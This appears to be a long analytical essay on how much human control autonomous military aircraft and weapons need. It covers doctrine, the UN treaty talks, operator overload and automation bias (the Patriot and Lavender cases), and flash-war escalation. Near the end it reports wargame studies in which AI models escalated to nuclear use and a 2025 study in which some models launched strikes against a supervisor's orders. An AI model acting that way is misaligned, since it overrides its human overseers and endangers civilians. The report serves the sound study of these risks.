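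The US Air Force's Doctrine Note 25-1 on artificial intelligence lets the level of human judgment vary with risk. A commander might let software choose the search pattern for a missing aircraft but insist on approving an attack in a city. This approach is sensible, but it depends on estimating risk correctly. If staff wrongly classify a mission as low-risk, they also remove the person who might have noticed the error.

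In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, proposed firmer limits for planners. It recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict. For most others, it recommended limits on the types of target, the length of the mission, the area and the number of attacks. It would also allow these weapons only where no civilians are present, which would rule out an attack on the launchers near the town but might permit one on warships far out at sea.

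These limits keep an early judgment valid for longer. In the road example, a planner could allow attacks only between 2 and 4 a.m., when a civilian vehicle passes every five hours on average. The chance that one arrives within ten minutes of the last check then falls from 28 per cent to about 3 per cent. The planner must know the traffic pattern to calculate this, so good intelligence before launch partly replaces a later human decision.

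A commander has a last chance at launch to check that the plan still makes sense. But a person who confirms only that the weather is good and the aircraft works adds little to the judgment about civilians.

### Choice of target and release of the weapon

The American definitions distinguish autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. A 2012 account by the Federation of American Scientists quotes the original directive, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

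An FPV drone that follows a marked tank after losing its link is semi-autonomous, because a person chose the tank. An aircraft that may attack any launcher it finds within ten kilometres is autonomous, even if a general approved the mission. The 2012 directive also barred semi-autonomous armed unmanned aircraft from choosing new targets after losing contact.

Some cases are harder to classify. An operator who selects four lorries parked together has chosen a specific group. If the operator selects "the convoy" and six more lorries join it, the software has to determine whether they are part of the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* questions whether the categories are precise enough for different kinds of target group. It also points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because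 of doctrine and policy. A commander could let such a weapon choose its own targets by changing an order or a setting, without buying a new aircraft.

The ICRC wants a person to make this choice whenever the target is a human being. Its 2021 recommendations would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people, partly because the ICRC considers letting a machine decide who dies wrong. Lawful targets are also harder to identify among people than among objects. A fighter jet is a military objective by its nature, while a man with a rifle may be a soldier, a police officer or a farmer guarding sheep.

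Few general policies require a person to approve the actual release of every weapon. Forces often require this approval under rules for a particular mission or test, which commanders can change much more easily than they could change a treaty or a law. In December 2025, for example, an operator aboard a radar aircraft authorised the MQ-28's missile shot.

### Calling off an attack

China's published position depends heavily on whether people can stop a weapon. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, they operate without human control throughout the task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. "Acceptable" weapons could be highly autonomous as long as they stayed under human control and people could suspend them at any time.

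If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, the ban would cover almost nothing that an air force would want to buy. The condition for acceptable weapons is stricter. Under a literal reading, an aircraft that kept attacking after jamming cut its link would not meet this condition, because nobody could suspend its attacks.

NATO and the ICRC also ask for a way to switch weapons off. The US directive requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions, but these are of little use if operators can't reach the controls or don't have time to use them. The legal duty to cancel an attack is a separate matter and applies only when someone learns in time that the attack would be unlawful.

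A force can build part of this check into the weapon. A missile might compare its view of the target with an earlier image and fly into the ground if a bus has appeared. The software detects the bus, but a person decided beforehand that a bus should end the attack. This works for changes that the designers thought of and the sensor can recognise.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles. Under one of them, people can work with machines in various ways and at various stages of a weapon's life, so each country could keep its own preferred moment for human decisions.

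Later drafts moved towards "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This combines the American word "judgment" with "control", which the ICRC and many other treaty supporters prefer. "Context-appropriate" is close to Britain's wording. The drafts linked the phrase to limits on targets, duration, area and scale, which gives it more substance than the 2019 principle. But a government could still argue that setting those limits before launch was enough in its context.

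The expert group working on the text adopted a report in September 2026. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, calls the report heavily watered down. He also describes how the convention's review conference in Geneva then weakened the next step in November.

A clear majority of states at first backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon the draft referred to a "framework protocol". Overnight this became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements, and then one whose status was unsettled. At about two in the morning the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions.

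The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write the instrument, and states will decide only after that whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

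Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Both reactions are understandable, because the group finally has a mandate to write something after years of discussion, but it has not agreed on the content, and the text may not become law.

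Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere without the consent of Russia or the United States, as others did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But neither country joined those treaties, and a ban without either country would not bind two of the forces most likely to use autonomous aircraft.

### What the United States and China said

The American and Chinese governments discussed AI at two meetings in autumn 2026. In September, Xi Jinping urged Donald Trump to keep AI "under human control", while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

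Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

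These statements set different standards. If people must be involved in any military decision, someone has to take part each time an unmanned aircraft chooses a target. If they must be involved only in launching a major operation, a president could approve a war in the morning and leave every attack that day to machines. Bessent did not say what makes an operation major, or whether involvement means giving an order, receiving a report, or something in between.

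Public knowledge of the agreement comes mainly from Bessent's spoken remarks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

By contrast, when Joe Biden met Xi in November 2024, the White House published a sentence affirming that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was narrow and had no means of verification, but officials could quote its words to each other. The 2026 understanding covers far more weapons and gives officers much less guidance, though it may still help by giving the new dialogue a subject.

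### Deciding early or at the moment of attack

An advantage of early control is that planners usually know more than the person who approves a shot. They have days to compare intelligence, consult lawyers and learn when a road is empty, while an operator may have a few seconds and a narrow video view. The Typhoon pilots over Libya misread a fight they were watching live, but a headquarters with other reports read it correctly.

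Requiring approval at release also lets the enemy stop every attack by jamming the link. In missile defence, there may be no time for approval. Supporters of early control can also argue that artillery crews and cruise missile planners have always made their judgments before impact, and that the law allows this. The proposal for meaningful human command is a developed version of this argument.

The comparison with a cruise missile is imperfect because the planner of a missile strike has usually chosen one building, studied its surroundings and estimated the harm from hitting it. A planner who allows attacks on any launcher in an area has never seen most of the places where weapons may land. That planner may be right about launchers in general without having judged the harm from attacking a particular one, such as a launcher beside a clinic.

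People who want control at the moment of attack care so much about the individual target because only someone who checks just before the strike can notice that the crew has surrendered or that a family has stopped to repair its car. That person can also answer for the decision afterwards. The argument assumes that the person has a good view, enough time and a real choice to refuse. Without these, late approval may be worse than careful planning because it gives false reassurance.

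Neither side has to win everywhere, because judgments go out of date at different speeds. Suppose a commander will accept a 5 per cent chance that a civilian vehicle or vessel has arrived since a person last checked. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the longest time for which the permission should last:

*t* = −*T* × ln(1 − 0.05)

At sea, with one civilian vessel every 50 hours, a decision to strike remains valid for about two and a half hours, so a commander could make it at launch and let the aircraft continue without a link. On the road, with one civilian vehicle every 30 minutes, it remains valid for about a minute and a half. Someone would have to check the target again shortly before the weapon was released, and an aircraft that had lost its link would have to hold its fire. Some enemy launchers would escape as a result, and an enemy who knew the rule would park more of them near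 towns.

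## Can a person still supervise when events move at machine speed?

On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, one of the US Air Force's senior procurement officers, warned a conference that pilots who direct CCA may receive more information than they can handle once the Air Force has connected all its sensors. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Cropsey wants to leave pilots with relatively simple decisions, much as a phone hides complicated electronics behind a touchscreen. It isn't clear how many CCA the Air Force expects each pilot to direct, but past suggestions range from three to eight.

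### How many aircraft can one person handle?

Robotics researchers call this number the fan-out. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood calculated it from two times. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to restore that performance.

number of aircraft = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

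If a CCA can work alone for 60 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the pilot can use those 60 seconds to help three others, and so can supervise four in total. If the enemy does something unexpected and the neglect time halves to 30 seconds, that number falls to 2.5. A pilot who took off with four CCA then has at least one too many, probably at the most difficult point in the flight.

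Even these figures are optimistic. The formula assumes that aircraft need help one at a time, that the person is never idle while one of them needs help, and that the person always turns to the right one. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, explain a later version that adds waiting time to the interaction time:

number of aircraft = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

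An aircraft may wait because the person supervising it is busy with another one or hasn't noticed a problem. The times in the table are invented.

| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, no waiting | 60 sec | 20 sec | 0 | 4 |
| Busy, no waiting | 30 sec | 20 sec | 0 | 2.5 |
| Quiet, with waiting | 60 sec | 20 sec | 20 sec | 2.5 |
| Busy, with waiting | 30 sec | 20 sec | 20 sec | 1.75 |
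| Quiet, better display, no waiting | 60 sec | 10 sec | 0 | 7 |
| Busy, better display, with waiting | 30 sec | 10 sec | 20 sec | 2 |

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) simulated one person supervising several identical aircraft. Including waiting time cut the predicted number of aircraft that person could control by up to 67 per cent, and most of the waiting happened because people had lost track of the situation. The predicted number still fell by 36 per cent under a highly automated arrangement in which the software went ahead unless the person objected, which should have removed most of the queue.

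Later researchers found that both formulas tend to give too high a number, partly because people decide for themselves when to check. An aircraft may be able to fly alone for ten minutes, but an operator who trusts it for only two will keep going back to it.

The formula assumes that the operator can spend all their time supervising, but a fighter pilot must also fly the aircraft and look out for missiles. In the quiet example, each CCA takes 20 seconds out of every 80, so four would take all of the pilot's time. If flying and looking out for missiles need half the pilot's attention, the limit is two CCA in the quiet example and one in the busy example. Computer simulations also suggest that teams do better when their operators have some capacity to spare.

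More autonomy can greatly raise fan-out, the number of aircraft one person can supervise. A CCA that can patrol alone for ten minutes and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention has a theoretical fan-out of 31. In past research, ratios have ranged from two or three people for one robot to one person for 12 to 16 robots. A ratio such as eight aircraft to one person therefore means very little unless the Air Force also specifies what the eight are doing.

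### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A supervisor short of time can save some by checking less carefully. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, either by acting on its mistakes or by failing to act because it gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it came from a machine.

The best-known military cases of automation bias involve the Patriot, an American air defence missile system. A Patriot battery in automatic mode fires unless an operator stops it, while in semi-automatic mode an operator has to authorise the shot.

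Early on 23 March 2003, local time, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew saw on their screen the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

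The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the many causes found by the RAF's inquiry. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no wider picture of the airspace and had not loaded one set of identification codes.

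The crew had also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had about a minute to decide. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A separate American investigation found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

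Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before anything fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s, describes how this safeguard failed. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no ballistic missile there to hit, the interceptor locked on to a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

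The Patriot's overall record in the war was good. Defense Science Board (2005), a report by the Pentagon's outside advisers, found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending and hit at least eight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the two shootdowns amount to one mistake for every 20,000 or so flights. But American Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft.

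When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a tiny error rate makes a large share of the alarms false. The crews had been taught to trust each alarm, but they should have expected about one in five to be wrong.

Automation bias is only part of the explanation. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did try the identification query, but it failed. Hawley blames the army more than the operators. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he traces the shootdowns to designers who left operators to deal with whatever the software couldn't, to known errors that nobody explained in training, and to what the army's own inquiry called "rote drills". He says the crew had under ten seconds to decide about the Tornado. The RAF's figure of about a minute seems more reliable, since its inquiry had the witness statements, but even a minute is very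 little time for operators to overrule a machine their instructors have praised.

### What experiments have found

Two studies published in 2026 tested how military people respond to advice from software. In *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identified aircraft in ten pictures as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether its source had been thoroughly tested. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under, all with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

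On the easier pictures, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task. Cadets also, sensibly, changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was well tested, but whether the source was human made little difference.

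Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than bias. This is less convincing, because the 45 per cent seems to include people who did not reject the advice but kept a correct first answer that already agreed with it. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easy pictures for which they would have received AI advice.

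The other study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), is closer to real targeting. Its researchers built a replica of an AI system that helps choose targets and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), a co-author, reports the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than when it came from intelligence officers, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. This gap disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. They found no evidence of automation bias.

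That is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to a computer, but weaker evidence that they would catch its mistakes. A person who approved 80 per cent of the software's targets and 90 per cent of the officers' would show aversion to the software, but might still approve most of its bad targets. The extra detail also made people more willing to accept the software's recommendations, which is an improvement only if the recommendations are sound.

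Neither experiment could reproduce a long shift, a queue of hundreds of targets or a commander demanding more. In research that Kahn and colleagues review, people make more automation errors with a machine that is always very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A participant who sees ten pictures has no time to develop the complacency that an operator could develop after a thousand correct alarms.

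### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The most serious reports of hurried checking come from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark about 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the system was about 90 per cent accurate. One source said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man (reprinted in Longreads, 2024).

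One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in a little over 200 hours. At half an hour per name, the same review would take nine officers about a year. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake, and checking that the target was male would catch only the women and girls among them. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

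The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) denies this account. In a statement published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says that being listed in it is never enough to make someone a target. According to the IDF, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander must then assess the expected harm to civilians before deciding whether to strike.

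The matter is hard to settle from outside. Abraham's sources are anonymous, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their claims. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty commanders required. The IDF's statement mostly describes its rules. It gives no figures for how long analysts spent on checks, and officers under pressure don't always follow procedures.

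Even if the 20-second figure is accurate, it may not be evidence of automation bias. If officers had been told that the list was good enough, they were following a policy, and better training in how to question software would have made little difference. The commanders who decided how much checking was enough would then be the ones to hold accountable.

The number of targets alone can also shorten the check on each one. Shereshevsky gives the example of people identifying 100 targets in a year and an AI system producing 50 in a day. At half an hour each, checking those 50 would take 25 hours of work every day. He also worries about the volume of targets even if every one is lawful. Armies have never attacked everything the law allows, partly because they couldn't find it all, and software is removing that limit. One remedy he discusses is to allow strikes that rely on such software only against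 high-value targets, or to presume them illegal above a fixed level of civilian harm.

### When people do worse without the machine

People also make terrible mistakes by ignoring machines. In July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. The system recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

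Tiredness and boredom also cause trouble. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report when it occasionally made a double jump. They began to miss more of the jumps within the first half hour. An army general who asked Hawley for help after the Patriot shootdowns described the operator's job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. The difficulty of staying alert is a reason to give monitoring tasks to software, but it also raises doubts about whether people can supervise that software.

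In some emergencies the person can't act at all. In 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona, and an automatic system pulled the aircraft out of its dive. The system acts only when a crash is imminent, so a mistaken intervention does very little harm, unlike a mistaken missile launch.

A more accurate machine can make errors rarer overall even if its operator becomes complacent and contributes much less. Suppose a machine is wrong once in ten decisions and an alert operator catches 80 per cent of the errors, so that two decisions in 100 go wrong. If a new version is wrong once in 100 decisions and its complacent operator catches only 20 per cent of the errors, fewer than one decision in 100 goes wrong.

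How much an operator adds depends largely on whether they have information that the machine doesn't. In Libya, headquarters could correct the Typhoon pilots because it had reports from people on the ground. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had the same radar track as their computer and the same lack of a reply from the Tornado. They had no good link to anyone who knew which friendly aircraft were due. A more sceptical crew might have waited, but they would have had little to base their doubts on.

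### Which remedies work

Simpler displays should help a pilot who directs CCA, because they shorten the interaction time. They may do less to reduce the time lost when the pilot fails to notice a problem, and a display designed to help can make performance worse. In one experiment with simulated unmanned aircraft, the operators who performed worst had a display that predicted when they would be overloaded and suggested ways to avoid it. They kept trying to perfect the whole schedule for every aircraft when they only needed to fix the next few minutes.

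Keeping the display simple can also conflict with letting the pilot check the software. A pilot who only has to move four aircraft needs very little on the screen, but one who has to approve an attack needs to see why the software classified the target as hostile. The Israeli experiments suggest that people do respond to such detail. Cropsey's comparison with a phone works well for moving aircraft but badly for approving attacks, because a phone's user hardly ever needs to know whether the electronics are right.

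There is some evidence that training helps people reject bad advice. The cadets followed it less than half as often as the public, and West Point teaches all its students about AI, but Kahn and colleagues can't show that the teaching was the cause. The cadets also identified more aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, 77 per cent against 52, though they still followed bad advice less often after the researchers adjusted for this. A little training may even do harm. An earlier survey of 9,000 people, from which the public sample came, found that people who knew least about AI distrusted it most, while those who knew slightly more were the most likely to rely on it too much.

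The army's attempt to fix the Patriot shows how hard it is to retrain whole units. The army decided that two people in a van could no longer manage the job, and planned a larger team at battalion headquarters with a better picture of the airspace. In tests of the new arrangement and software in 2006, Hawley found that shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The crews had not reached the standard required before the tests, so the result doesn't prove that the larger team was a bad idea. By 2017 the army was teaching operators to question the system's classifications and including incidents like those of 2003 in their training. But Hawley thought the courses were still too short, and soldiers often moved to other jobs before they became expert at this one.

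Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall wants operators to build trust in CCA through simulations and exercises (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute recommended in 2022 that pilots help with the design from early on (Losey, 2022, *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*). Both suggestions are sensible, provided that the exercises include many cases where the software is wrong, because a pilot who has only seen a CCA perform well will learn to trust it whether or not it deserves trust.

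Limiting the number of aircraft is the simplest remedy, and research on fan-out supports it. The limit should be based on the busiest part of the mission, since a pilot can't send two CCA away when a fight begins. The Air Force could make the limit less restrictive by giving the extra aircraft a simple, safe task, such as holding position, when the pilot is overloaded, or by letting another crew take them over. Public tests have so far produced no figures on any of this, and in the October 2026 flight an F-22 pilot controlled only one CCA.

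Forced pauses have the most mixed record. A delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the aircraft was about to change its flight path, which would have given the computer new information. The standby rule introduced afterward was a forced pause, but it failed to save the F-18 because an order to prepare also removed the last obstacle to firing. A pause should end only on a separate, unmistakable command. It should also give people new information, since looking at the same screen for ten more seconds may only make them more certain.

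After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own controllers to approve every launch. No Patriot fired again in that war, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so nobody found out whether the controllers could have responded in time. Hawley thinks they often could not have, and that a large missile attack would overwhelm people who insisted on approving each shot. He accepts a highly automatic mode for such an attack but objects to leaving it on when many friendly aircraft are flying.

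## Does machine speed raise the risk of escalation, and when is slower better?

If people who approve each shot can't keep up with a large missile attack, an air force has a reason to automate its defences, and its enemies then have a reason to automate their attacks. In 2017 John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, who ran an AI company, called the likely outcome "hyperwar". They described autonomous swarms fighting on land, at sea, in the air and in cyberspace without waiting for human decisions (C4ISRNET, 2017). They expected "the minimization of human decision-making in the vast majority of processes" that war has traditionally required. In a later talk, which NSI summarised, they said the time needed to complete the OODA loop might fall almost to zero.

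Elsa Kania's 2017 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, describes similar expectations among some thinkers in China's armed forces, who anticipate a battlefield "singularity" after which people can no longer keep up with the pace of combat. But CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* found that most Chinese writers on the subject expect people to stay in command, especially at the strategic level, but to have only limited control over machines in tactical fighting. Many seemed influenced by the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide wars. NDU Press (2025) also describes Chinese writers who want AI to predict how a commander's options will turn out, and others who doubt it can fully replace people.

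The argument that one side's speed compels the other's has four premises:

1. Software can make most combat decisions faster than people can.
2. Faster decisions make the whole force faster.
3. The faster force usually wins.
4. A slower force can catch up only by taking its own people out of the decisions.

The first claim has growing support, at least for planning tasks like those in the DASH experiments. The second is only partly true, because better software does little to shorten flight times or the work of rearming an aircraft. The evidence for the third is much weaker than its popularity suggests. The fourth is probably the weakest, because a slower force can also hide, scatter its aircraft, feed the faster side false data or bomb its airfields. In Ukraine, many units responded to jamming by controlling drones through fibre-optic cable, which keeps a person in control.

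The race can go ahead even if some of these premises are false, because governments act on what they believe. Petraeus and Flanagan (2026) state the belief in *The Autonomous Battlefield*: "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose." Petraeus is a retired general who commanded American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, so officers are likely to take the claim seriously. But the article's main combat example doesn't support it. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only unmanned ground vehicles and aircraft, and lost none of them to jamming. Human operators controlled the machines throughout, watching shared video and timing each move by hand.

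### How a flash war could start

Petraeus and Flanagan also warn that if both sides' systems respond at machine speed, the result within minutes could be "an escalated exchange that no human commander intended or authorized". Paul Scharre of CNAS calls such an exchange a "flash war". The US Air Force's Doctrine Note 25-1 similarly warns of responses too fast for "human firewalls", the people who might otherwise stop them.

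Suppose two countries patrol a disputed strait with armed unmanned aircraft. One country's aircraft turns sharply to avoid a collision. The other country's software classifies the turn as the start of an attack and fires missiles. The first country's software treats the launch as proof of hostile intent and fires at the other side's aircraft and their supporting radar. Both systems are working as programmed, and neither commander has decided to start a battle.

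How bad the escalation gets depends on how quickly each side replies and how much it fires. In the table, one side fires four weapons, the two sides then take turns replying, and their commanders stop the fighting just after the ten-minute mark.

| Size of each reply | Total weapons fired, one reply every five minutes | Total weapons fired, one reply every two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Half the last attack | 7 | 7 |
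| Equal to the last attack | 12 | 24 |
| Twice the last attack | 28 | 252 |

Replying faster makes an exchange nine times larger when each reply is twice the size of the last attack, but it makes no difference when each reply is half the size, because the exchange then dies out on its own. The rules that set how strongly software replies can therefore matter as much as how fast it replies.

The name "flash war" comes from the stock market's flash crash of May 2010. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania puts the losses at about $1 trillion and says unexpected behaviour by trading algorithms made them worse. Exchanges then introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading in a share if its price moves too far too quickly. Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no such safeguard.

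An exchange can halt trading because every trade passes through it and every trader has accepted its rules, but nobody can halt both sides of a battle. Share prices also recovered most of their losses the same day, and exchanges cancelled some of the worst trades, whereas deaths from a missile strike cannot be reversed.

In another way, the comparison with automated trading makes a flash war look more likely than it is. A trading program can act thousands of times a second at almost no cost. A missile may need a minute to fly 60 kilometres, and an aircraft that has fired all its missiles has to return to base for more. A flash war in the air would probably take minutes or hours, so commanders would have some time to stop it if they found out what was happening.

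We can't tell from the fighting in Ukraine how likely this is. Small Wars Journal argued in August 2026 that fully autonomous weapons, if they are already appearing in combat, leave far less room for de-escalation in a crisis. But Russia and Ukraine were at full-scale war long before such weapons appeared, so another exchange of fire between machines there would not start a war.

### What AI players do in simulated crises

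Most recent simulations test a related danger, that AI models may recommend escalation when they advise or play national leaders. The results depend heavily on how the researchers set up the game.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describe a game in which AI models played two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players avoided war, even after one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts gave Red the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each of the three versions only a few times and don't claim to have found the cause.

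In a much larger test published in August, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8 and 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose to use the weapons in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, so a commander who asked a model the same question twice might well have received different advice.

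Small changes to a prompt can also affect how much language models escalate. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, scripted nine rounds of a crisis, had nine models decide the tenth, and varied only the language. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. The game favored a strike unusually strongly, because only one side had nuclear weapons and using them won the game. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland and counted harsh words and economic pressure as escalation, along with military moves. All eight models escalated more when the prompt stressed coercion, and an appeal to norms strongly reduced escalation.

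The simulation that attracted the most attention is in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026), in which three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models had eight ways to make concessions or surrender and never chose any of them.

Payne's results on deadlines bear most closely on speed, although the deadline was a number of turns and the models didn't have to think any faster. In games with no stated time limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of the games. The models escalated in these games because they were about to lose. A model that looks cautious in one test may therefore be dangerous in another.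 The games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

Payne also added accidents, which sometimes replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one without the opponent knowing it was an accident. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks resulted from accidents. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, questions the design of this rule. Payne's accidents always made things worse, whereas real ones can also leave a weapon unfired. The simulated accidents still illustrate how small risks add up. They occurred in 86 per cent of the games, which averaged nearly 16 turns with two moves per turn. A chance of about 6 per cent per move would produce that rate. Two air forces whose machines meet hundreds of times a day would need a far lower error rate.

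Researchers disagree about why the models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the texts that models learn from, because strategists have written much more about threats than about accepting defeat. They add that games between models are evidence about models, not people. League and Dawson suspect that the cause is the goals researchers give the players. They propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one model, varying the goals and whether the model picks moves from a menu or writes its own. These runs would be cheap and would help show whether developers need to change the models or users need to change their instructions.

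Both explanations may be right. Earlier work also found escalation in a range of models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Developers have since released much stronger models than any used in these studies, so the exact percentages are already dated. None of the studies tested a flash war, in which machines act before any leader has asked for advice.

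### What human players did

Two games with human players address that question more directly. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a game its team ran in 2023 with 29 people who had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played through a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. One group knew how advanced the rival's AI was and the other didn't. The rival's moves followed a script that grew steadily more violent. In the first round the groups' choices did not differ significantly, and most players in both combined several tools, such as diplomacy and economic pressure, rather than relying on force alone.

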